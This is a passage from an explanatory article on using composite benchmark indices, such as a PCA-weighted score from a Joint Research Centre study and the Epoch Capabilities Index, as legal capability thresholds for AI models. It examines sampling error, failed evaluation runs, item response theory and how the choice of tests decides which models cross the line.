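| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 63.5 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 87.8 | 61.9 | 0.798 |
| Nova Pro | 68.8 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 0.739 |
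| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 0.523 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | 26.5 | −2.658 |

The averages and standard deviations are fixed once the table is complete, so the whole calculation reduces to one line, with scores written as fractions of 1:

score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

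Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, M its score on MATH level 5 and H its score on HumanEval.

For GPT-4o, the four products are 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79. They add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The study's table has 0.993, and the difference comes from rounding in the published weights. This would matter in a real rule, because the study invites developers to put their own numbers into the formula. A developer whose model had exactly GPT-4o's scores would get 0.98 and conclude that the model was below a line at 0.99. Publishing the unrounded weights would fix this. The imaginary model scores 1.34, well above the line.

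#### How equal the weights are

PCA gave the four benchmarks nearly equal shares of the total weight: 26.4 per cent for MMLU-Pro, 25.1 each for GPQA-diamond and MATH, and 23.3 for HumanEval. These shares apply to the standardised scores. In raw scores, a percentage point on GPQA-diamond counts for about two-thirds more than a point on HumanEval (3.27 against 1.98), because the models' GPQA-diamond scores vary less, with a standard deviation of about 15 points against 24 for HumanEval.

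In this example, the plain mean and PCA put the top 14 models in the same order and place the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected the two methods to agree closely. They recommend a simplified version for an authority that wants a method most people can understand, which rescales each benchmark to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted mean. The weights come from PCA or from the authority's own view of what is important. With equal weights, a threshold set at GPT-4o's score would be 63.8 per cent.

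The first component captured 69 per cent of the variance, which is what four tests would produce if every pair had a correlation of about 0.59. The next two captured 18 and 6 per cent.

#### Failed runs in the data

Some of the scores are plainly wrong, as the study acknowledges. DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom because it kept reaching its output length limit before it gave an answer. A regulator relying on the table would have exempted it. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3 per cent on the hardest mathematics questions, slightly more than o1-preview. Both Llama 2 models have 39.3 per cent on GPQA-diamond, the column's average, so these are probably among the missing scores that the researchers filled in statistically.

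Four rows look least trustworthy: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and the two Llama 2 models. Repeating the calculation without them raises the first component's share from 69 to about 78 per cent, so the failed runs had obscured some of the agreement between the tests. The weights also change. The near-zero scores had raised the standard deviation on MMLU-Pro from about 12 points to 20, and because PCA divides by the standard deviation, each MMLU-Pro point counted for less. Without those scores, a point on MMLU-Pro counts for more than a point on GPQA-diamond instead of less. The same nine models still reach GPT-4o's line, but Qwen2.5-72B only just does. A regulator using PCA would therefore have to check the results of weak models that no rule covers, because those results help set the weights for the strong ones.

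#### Where the line comes from

The formula ranks the models but does not determine where the threshold should be. Hobbhahn and colleagues arbitrarily chose GPT-4o as the threshold, as of February 2025, and leave the actual decision to the enforcement authority, which would weigh legal, policy and risk considerations. They noted that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Moving the threshold from GPT-4o to o1-preview would cut the number of models covered from nine to two, a far larger effect than choosing between PCA and a plain mean.

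The study calls its example a proof of concept and states that a real implementation would have to be "significantly more rigorous". In its own checks, adding random noise and removing benchmarks left the ranking largely intact. It proposes updates every six months and a first test that takes little effort to run, so that weak models need not take the rest. The Joint Research Centre released the study in October 2025 with five others, to inform the implementation of the AI Act. Outside experts wrote all six, and the editors state that readers should not take them as the Commission's position.

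### Item response theory

PCA needs a complete table, so the gaps in this one had to be filled with guesses. Item response theory (IRT) can handle missing scores. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams, and it estimates each student's ability and each exam's difficulty together.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

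expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model's expected score to rise from 20 to 80 per cent, its capability has to increase by about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML gives some information over a much wider range of capability.

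The formula also works in reverse, giving an estimate of capability from a score. A score of 59 per cent on WeirdML implies a capability of about 150, as does 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Two models that took different tests can therefore be compared, provided enough other models took both tests for the two curves to be estimated.

A legal rule that used IRT could leave out a missing score and accept a less certain result. A plain mean can't do this safely, because a developer could raise its model's average by skipping the hardest test. Under IRT, skipping a hard test brings no automatic advantage, because the formula adjusts for difficulty. However, a developer can't work out its own result with simple arithmetic, because each estimate depends on the scores of all the other models.

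### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the method that became the index. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers collaborated on it, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product, and its code is public. The index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with results for 264 models.

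*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's new way of calculating uncertainty, which produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90 per cent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale, have no interval because every other model is measured relative to them. A regulator could make its reference model one of these fixed points, so that each interval would describe a model's distance from the legal line.

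The intervals can be wide. In Epoch AI's data to August 2026, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a value of 129.4, with an interval from 125.0 to 131.2. For Qwen3-Max, the interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Qwen3-Max's interval spans more than a year of progress.

Intervals are wide partly because the curve flattens near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of the index and a set of very hard mathematics problems from FrontierMath. A score of 50 per cent puts an AI model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 per cent puts it at 176, give or take 4. The curve is about five times flatter at 95 per cent, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimate. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores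 are between 10 and 90 per cent after adjustment. A model that scored above 90 per cent on almost everything would therefore have no index value until someone tested it on harder benchmarks, which would leave a gap in a rule aimed at the most capable models.

#### Current values

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A line at GPT-4o's level would be about 45 points below that record.

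Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model that leads another on the general index can trail it on one of these. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

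Fable 5.1 went from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in the October newsletter. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so it warns that a model's score may shift slightly as new results arrive, even if the model's own data have not changed. If a law had set its threshold at 165, Fable 5.1 would have crossed it after release without any change to the model. The law could avoid this by using the index as it stood on a particular date, but that version would lack the new benchmarks that keep the index useful.

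Epoch AI also cautions that highly specialised models may receive low values despite being very capable in their own field. It warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks and that the results they report may be selective. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting independent results. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the original paper, describes the work as "just an early attempt" and calls for better ways to ensure that scores are comparable.

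An index value is also hard to translate into practical ability. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the independent evaluator METR. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

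### How Anthropic uses a composite index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index and has used it in judging a capability threshold. The system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview includes this version (Anthropic, April 2026). A third-party note on Epoch AI says it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so values on the two indices are not directly comparable.

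Anthropic was interested in how fast the index was rising, since a sudden acceleration might mean that AI was speeding up AI research. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analyst placed the start of the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The index informed this decision, but no value or rate would have triggered the threshold automatically.

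The wide range shows how much depends on the choice of trend line. METR later published a graph of Anthropic's models on the internal index, with a trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the points quite well. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell which account is right, because METR was not allowed to share most of the underlying data.

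Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise and then decides by feel whether the new model crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good but disagrees with the one on automated research. A published threshold on a composite index would address the complaint about deciding by feel, but it would also bind the company to a measure that can move by several points for reasons unrelated to the risk.

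Companies are now discussing shared limits of this kind. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposes that developers adopt common limits and not cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan considers the trends in both loss and ECI. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, but a benchmark composite does because it tests the finished model.

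### Whether the tests measure something in common

Scores on different tests rise together, which is the basis for combining them into a composite. Each test measures general ability, but its scores also depend on features of that test, such as its style of question. When a regulator averages several tests, the shared part remains and the test-specific effects partly cancel out.

The study's 69 per cent gives a rough estimate of how much averaging helps. Suppose all four tests reflect the common ability equally, and each pair has a correlation of 0.59. Then 59 per cent of the variation in any one test comes from the common ability and 41 per cent from the test itself. Averaging the four tests leaves the common 59 parts unchanged but cuts the test-specific 41 to about 10. The common ability therefore accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the average, compared with 59 per cent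 in a single test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension predicts models' results on 39 benchmarks very well. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its index, although this is partly circular because the index is built from those benchmarks.

Comparing two composites built in different ways is a better check. The Joint Research Centre study used four benchmarks and PCA, while the ECI uses dozens of benchmarks and IRT. They share only GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. The seven models at the top of the study's table also exceed GPT-4o on the ECI, by at least a point. In Epoch AI's data, the three versions of GPT-4o range from 128.8 to 129.4, and no model that the study placed below GPT-4o is above 129, apart from DeepSeek-R1, whose run had failed. This close agreement suggests that a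 composite is more than an artefact of one formula.

Scores can rise together without measuring a single ability. Newer models tend to have more training compute, better data and better methods, which improve almost everything at once. Older schoolchildren read better and run faster than younger ones, but reading and running are separate abilities. Epoch AI says of its own correlations that benchmarks whose results span many years will tend to agree, because models far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test. It also finds a second pattern in the scores after removing the general one, and calls it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

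The cause of the correlation hardly matters to a regulator who wants to separate leading models from weak ones, but it matters close to the line, where models have similar overall strength. Among the 29 models with usable rows in the study's table, scores on MMLU-Pro and MATH level 5 have a correlation of 0.73. Among the eight models ranked 8th to 15th, which include GPT-4o, the correlation is almost exactly zero. Some of this drop is inevitable, since models with similar totals must offset a weakness on one test with a strength on another. But these are the models whose legal status depends on where the line is drawn. Qwen2.5-72B beats GPT-4o by 13 points in mathematics and loses to it by 8 in programming. The study's formula ranks it above GPT-4o, while the ECI ranks it above two versions of GPT-4o and below the third.

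## Whether a small gap in scores is a real difference

Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.108 and GPT-4o, the reference model, scores 0.993. If GPT-4o had answered seven more GPQA-diamond questions correctly, the two models would have tied. Mistral Large falls short of the threshold by the equivalent of three questions. Gaps this small may reflect ability, luck or the way the testers ran the models, and statistical methods can estimate only the effect of luck.

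### The chance error in one score

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions. Its makers could have written 198 others of the same kind, and every model would have scored slightly differently on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. A score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool, and an analyst can calculate the estimate's typical error.

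Let p be the share of the pool that the model would answer correctly. Each question in the test then adds 1 to the model's total with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. A correct answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the average squared distance from the average, called the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent questions add up, giving np(1 − p) for n questions. Dividing the total by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

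standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-4o answered 87 of the 198 questions correctly, or 43.9 per cent. The standard error of this score is √(0.439 × 0.561 / 198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 37 to 51 per cent. Because the number of questions is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

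Of the other three tests, MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, MATH level 5 has 1,324 and HumanEval has 164. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not give the counts, but their table allows a partial check. Every GPQA-diamond score in it corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, except the two Llama 2 models' 39.3 per cent, which is probably the filled-in value. Every HumanEval score corresponds to a whole number out of 164. This suggests that the scores come from single runs, since an average of three runs would usually fall between whole numbers. The study recommends three runs for both tests.

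### The interval around GPT-4o

For a weighted sum of scores, each standard error counts in proportion to its weight, and the squares add up:

standard error of the sum = √((w1 × SE1)² + (w2 × SE2)² + …)

This holds when the errors are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for tests that share no questions. The table shows the calculation for GPT-4o's composite, assuming the researchers used the full tests.

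| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o's score (%) | Standard error (points) | Weight | Weight × standard error | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5 | 0.40 | 2.60 | 0.010 | 0.7 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9 | 3.53 | 3.27 | 0.115 | 80.5 |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 47.6 | 1.37 | 2.30 | 0.032 | 6.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2 | 2.32 | 1.98 | 0.046 | 12.8 |

The composite's standard error is 0.13, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 1.24. Qwen2.5-72B (1.108), Mistral Large (0.942) and GPT-4o mini (0.798) fall inside that interval, and Nova Pro (0.739) falls just outside it.

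GPQA-diamond accounts for four-fifths of the composite score's variance because it has few questions and the largest weight. Adding a million questions to MMLU-Pro would leave the composite's standard error at 0.13, while expanding GPQA-diamond to 1,000 questions would cut it to 0.08. A regulator who wants a more precise composite should therefore fund more questions for the smallest heavily weighted test.

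A plain mean has the same problem. GPT-4o's mean of 63.8 has a standard error of 1.1 points, and its interval, from 61.6 to 66.0, contains the scores of the same three models. The imaginary model that went unregulated because it scored 67.0 was less than half a standard error below the threshold of 67.5. The two extra GPQA-diamond points that would have made it subject to the rule amount to four questions.

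### Comparing two models question by question

Comparing Qwen2.5-72B's score with an interval around GPT-4o's score ignores the chance error in Qwen2.5-72B's score. If the two models had taken separate tests, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.19, which is larger than Qwen2.5-72B's lead of 0.115.

The models took the same tests, however, which allows a more precise comparison. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both models score lower and the difference between them changes little. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences.

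On GPQA-diamond, Qwen2.5-72B answered 89 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 87. Suppose the models were both right or both wrong on 150 of the 198 questions. Of the other 48, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right on 25 and GPT-4o alone on 23. Only these 48 questions provide evidence about which model is better. The standard error of the difference is about √48 / 198, or 3.5 points, compared with 5.0 points if the analyst treats the two scores as independent.

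That pattern of agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. If the same correlation held on all four tests, the standard error of the difference between the composites would fall from 0.19 to 0.13. Gemini 1.5 Flash's lead of 0.344 over GPT-4o would then be statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.60, compared with −0.02 to 0.71 without pairing. Qwen2.5-72B's lead would still be uncertain, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.37.

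A paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, which a published average does not include. A regulator that bases its threshold on a reference model should therefore keep that model's individual answers, particularly since the developer may later withdraw the model. If the regulator keeps only the number 0.993, any good or bad luck in GPT-4o's original run stays in the threshold and affects every later comparison.

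Two models can differ on individual benchmarks even when the gap between their composite scores is too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen2.5-72B's 12.7-point lead in mathematics is more than six standard errors, even without pairing, and GPT-4o's 2.1-point lead on MMLU-Pro is more than three. Both differences are real, but they favor different models, so they partly cancel in the composite, and noise from GPQA-diamond hides the remaining gap.

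A gap in scores is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the test has. A two-point gap is a clear difference on MMLU-Pro but could easily be due to chance on GPQA-diamond, so the "negligible margin of error" in the European Code of Practice cannot sensibly be the same number of points for every test.

### What repeated runs can remove

Most models answer with some randomness, so a second run on the same questions gives a slightly different score. Miller separates this randomness from the chance involved in which questions are on the test. In a simple example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance in a score and the randomness of the answers for two-thirds.

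Repeated runs reduce only the second part. Two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. If these fractions held for GPT-4o, running the three smaller tests three times each would reduce the composite's standard error from 0.13 to about 0.10. Unlimited runs would reduce it to about 0.075, and the interval would still contain the scores of Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large. Repetition would help even less for a model that nearly always gives the same answer to the same question.

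Analysts can understate the standard error by counting repeated attempts at a task as separate questions. Artificial Analysis makes 198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also the number of questions in GPQA-diamond, but those attempts cover only 66 tasks, each tried three times. For a model that scores 50 per cent, the standard error is 3.6 points with 198 separate questions, compared with 4.6 points for the 66 repeated tasks under Miller's assumptions.

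The rule exists because of what models can do outside the test, so the choice of questions matters even if a law defines its trigger as the score on these exact 198 questions. That definition would make the law easier to apply, because the only remaining error would come from randomness in the answers, which regulators could reduce as far as they liked with repeated runs. But a model could cross the line only because the questions happened to suit it, and so meet the legal definition without having the ability that the definition is meant to detect.

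### How many questions a small gap requires

To plan a comparison, a tester has to decide how small a gap the test should detect, how often it should succeed, and how often it may report a difference between equal models. Miller uses the common choices of an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of questions is then

n = 7.85 × V / gap²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single question. The gap is squared, so detecting one that is half as large takes four times as many questions.

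Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap requires 969 questions, but the calculation contains an error. The example assumes that each model's expected scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, V is 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. The correct value reduces the requirement to about 730 questions. Both figures are a best case because they leave out the randomness of the models' answers. With K sampled answers per question, V rises to 1/12 + 1/(3K). The table shows the corrected results, rounded.

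| Gap to detect | One answer per question | Three answers per question | Unlimited answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,600 | 1,700 | 730 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 3,800 | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 15,000 | 6,500 |

Of the four benchmarks in the study, only MMLU-Pro has enough questions to detect a two-point gap when each question is answered once. GPQA-diamond can reliably detect gaps of about 13 points with one answer per question and about 7 points with ten.

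### Small tests and related questions

New benchmarks are often smaller than old ones because hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. They also show that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow on small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time.

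The formula fails most obviously at extreme scores. If a model solved all 164 HumanEval problems, p(1 − p) would be zero and so would the standard error, which would imply that the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older method that handles such cases. Here it gives a range from 97.7 to 100 per cent. They also recommend Bayesian methods, which can estimate the probability that one model is better than another. For Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, that probability is about three in four, based on a rough calculation without pairing. A regulator might consider this enough to justify a closer look at Qwen2.5-72B but not a penalty.

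Related questions cause a larger error. If ten questions concern the same passage of text, one error in interpreting the passage may make all ten of a model's answers wrong, so the ten results provide much less information than results from ten unrelated questions. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. On a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

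*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) demonstrated this with GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a school mathematics problem from a template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small model on them. The scores typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten versions each. In the second case, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

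The larger set of benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would have more sampling error, because they suggest saving money by running only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A score of 50 per cent on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points. In an equally weighted average of six tests, this subset alone would contribute 1.2 points of error, compared with 0.7 from the original four tests combined.

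The choice of the 50 tasks also matters, because the full test draws on only 12 software projects. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems and found that scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks typically varied by 7.1 points, while scores on 40 tasks from two projects varied by 9.0. Spreading the tasks over eight projects made the scores slightly more stable than random selection. But giving every project an equal chance of selection lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because the full test contains far more tasks from some projects than from others. A regulator would have to test the reference model on the same subset, or the threshold would be too high.

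### The study's own noise test

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by adding random noise to every benchmark score and checking how the ranking changed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Tau was 0.966 with 2.5 percentage points of noise and 0.913 with 5 points. For 10 points, they report two values, 0.7208 and 0.8182. With 33 models, only 0.8182 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs.

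Noise of 2.5 points on each test, the smallest of the amounts they describe as large, changes the composite by about 0.13, which is the same as GPT-4o's standard error from the limited number of questions. This noise level therefore shows roughly what ordinary sampling error does to the ranking, and the other two levels show the effect of errors two and four times as large.

High agreement across the ranking is weak evidence about the models near the threshold. The 33 models range from −3.96 to 3.11, more than 50 standard errors, so most pairs are very unlikely to swap. A tau of 0.966 means that 9 of the 528 pairs changed places. The legal outcome depends only on the 32 pairs that include GPT-4o. If the three models nearest to GPT-4o all crossed to the wrong side of it, as few as five pairs might swap, and tau could still be 0.981.

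At the mildest noise level, about one model would change sides of the threshold on average, assuming that the noise also affects GPT-4o. That model would almost always be Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini or Nova Pro. One error among 33 models is a good result for a research ranking, but it is a worse result for a legal rule, because only those five models were in doubt.

### Errors that more questions do not cure

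A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of mistakes in how the testers ran the model. The clearest case in the study is DeepSeek-R1, which scored 7.1 per cent on GPQA-diamond, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model reasons at length before answering, and it repeatedly reached its output limit, set in tokens (word fragments), before it gave an answer. The testers marked missing answers wrong.

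The standard errors do not reveal this failure. DeepSeek-R1's composite is the study's most conspicuous mistake, yet its standard error is 0.09, smaller than the 0.13 for GPT-4o's reference score. Comparing scores with the guessing rate does reveal the problem with the GPQA-diamond result. It also casts doubt on the result for QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, which answered three of the 198 questions correctly but solved 80.5 per cent of the programming problems. The same check would miss DeepSeek-R1's 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which looks like the score of an ordinary weak model.

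For real use, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a standard procedure in which models reason before answering, see no worked examples, and run at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the answers are). The procedure doesn't specify an output limit, the setting that caused the failure. Artificial Analysis allows reasoning models the maximum output that their developers permit and gives other models up to 16,384 tokens. This is less uniform than a single limit, but under a single low limit, scores would partly measure how briefly a model reasons.

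The program that reads the answers can introduce a similar error. If it looks for a letter and the model writes "40 metres", it may mark a correct answer wrong. If this happened to 3 per cent of GPT-4o's correct answers on all four tests, its composite would fall from 0.99 to about 0.81, and Mistral Large would overtake it.

Temperature can also change a model's average score. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from one-third to certainty. At normal temperature the model scores 67 per cent on average. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more likely answer, and the average rises to 75 per cent, although its knowledge is the same. Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for models that don't reason and normally 0.6 for those that do, whereas the European proposal uses 1 for all models. A regulator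 should not compare a score from one procedure with a threshold set under the other.

#### Tools and computing budget

For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the budget can matter more than any of these settings. FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs published in October 2026, gives an agent 21 long machine-learning tasks and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 45.4 on the smallest budget to 52.4 on the middle one and 58.8 on the largest. The same model could therefore score above or below a threshold of 50 depending only on its budget.

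Kimi K3.1 Pro gained much less, rising from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. The gap between the two models on FrontierML therefore grew from 20 points to 29 as the budget increased, though the exact figures are uncertain with only 21 tasks. A low-budget test would understate the stronger model's lead, which is a problem for the approach Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. They would give agents a few basic tools for running commands, using Python and editing code. They argue that testers need not get the best possible performance out of each model, because a rule based on a reference model needs only relative differences. This assumes that extra resources raise all models' scores equally.

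The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A low budget shows what a casual user could do with the model and keeps the test affordable for small developers. A well-funded attacker could spend far more than $200, so a rule about severe misuse needs results from larger budgets. Testers also need to retest the reference model at each budget, because a threshold set with $10 of computing is of little use for judging a model tested with $200.

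### Gaps between the leading models

Current leaderboards show gaps of a size that these errors can produce. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55 on version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. It placed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra.

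The standard error of such a score is probably at least one point, because several of the index's nine evaluations have only 40 to 132 tasks and together they make up most of its weight. This estimate assumes scores near 50 per cent, unrelated tasks and the same benefit from repeated runs as in Miller's example. It leaves out the error in AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating needs a different calculation. Without pairing, two models would have to be about three points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. Chance could therefore easily explain Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point improvement on its predecessor.

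These scores are from the models' top effort settings, which let them reason longest and cost the most. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. If a rule capped spending on each task, the two models might no longer score the same.

Epoch AI's intervals also overlap at the top of its ranking. In its data from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). Overlapping intervals don't always mean that two models are indistinguishable, because some of the error comes from the benchmarks and affects both models in the same way, but a gap of 0.3 points is tiny compared with the intervals. The intervals also extend about three times as far above the scores as below them. A legal threshold of 165 would exempt both models on their published scores, even though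 both intervals include values well above it.

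## How the choice of tasks decides which models cross the line

Adding questions to a test reduces chance error, but it can't show whether mathematics should count as much as programming. Whoever picks the tests and sets their weights decides which abilities matter, and for models close to the threshold, that decision determines whether the rule covers them.

### Removing one test at a time

The four-benchmark data from Hobbhahn and colleagues show how much the choice of benchmarks affects which models reach the threshold. The table below uses plain averages, with GPT-4o as the threshold, and recalculates them with each benchmark left out in turn. Bold scores reach the threshold. The last column counts the models the rule would cover, including GPT-4o.

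| Tests averaged | GPT-4o (threshold) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 63.8 | **66.4** | **64.7** | 63.5 | 61.9 | 9 |
| Without MMLU-Pro | 60.6 | **65.7** | **62.5** | **61.4** | **61.4** | 11 |
| Without GPQA-diamond | 70.4 | **70.7** | **71.3** | **70.6** | 67.7 | 10 |
| Without MATH level 5 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 65.1 | 7 |
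| Without HumanEval | 55.0 | **61.1** | **58.9** | **55.7** | 53.2 | 10 |

Removing any one test from the average changes the outcome for at least one model. Six models stay above GPT-4o whichever test is removed, and 22 stay below it. The other four are above or below it depending on which tests are included.

Qwen2.5-72B leads GPT-4o by 12.7 points in mathematics and 1.0 on GPQA-diamond, and trails by 7.9 on HumanEval and 2.1 on MMLU-Pro. Across the four tests it leads by 3.7 points in total, or 0.9 on average. Without the mathematics test it trails by 9.0 in total, or 3.0 on average. Removing a test takes a covered model below the threshold whenever the model's lead on that test is larger than its total lead.

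Which models cross the threshold therefore depends on the reference model's strengths. GPT-4o is good at programming and weak at mathematics for a model of its overall level, so including HumanEval keeps other models below the threshold and including MATH puts them above it. If the reference model had the same average but the opposite strengths, different models would cross.

A regulator can also produce these effects by changing the tests' weights. If MATH counted for 15 per cent of the average instead of 25, with the other three tests sharing the rest equally, Qwen2.5-72B would be exempt. If MATH counted for 30 per cent, Mistral Large would be covered. Few people could explain why any of these weights is the right one. With the study's own weights, derived from principal component analysis, deleting one test at a time produces the same crossings as with the plain average, except that Gemini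 1.5 Flash stays just above the threshold without MATH.

Luck explains some of this, since Mistral Large crosses by less than a point each time, well within its sampling error. But Qwen2.5-72B's lead in mathematics is far too large to be luck, so its status depends on whether the list includes mathematics.

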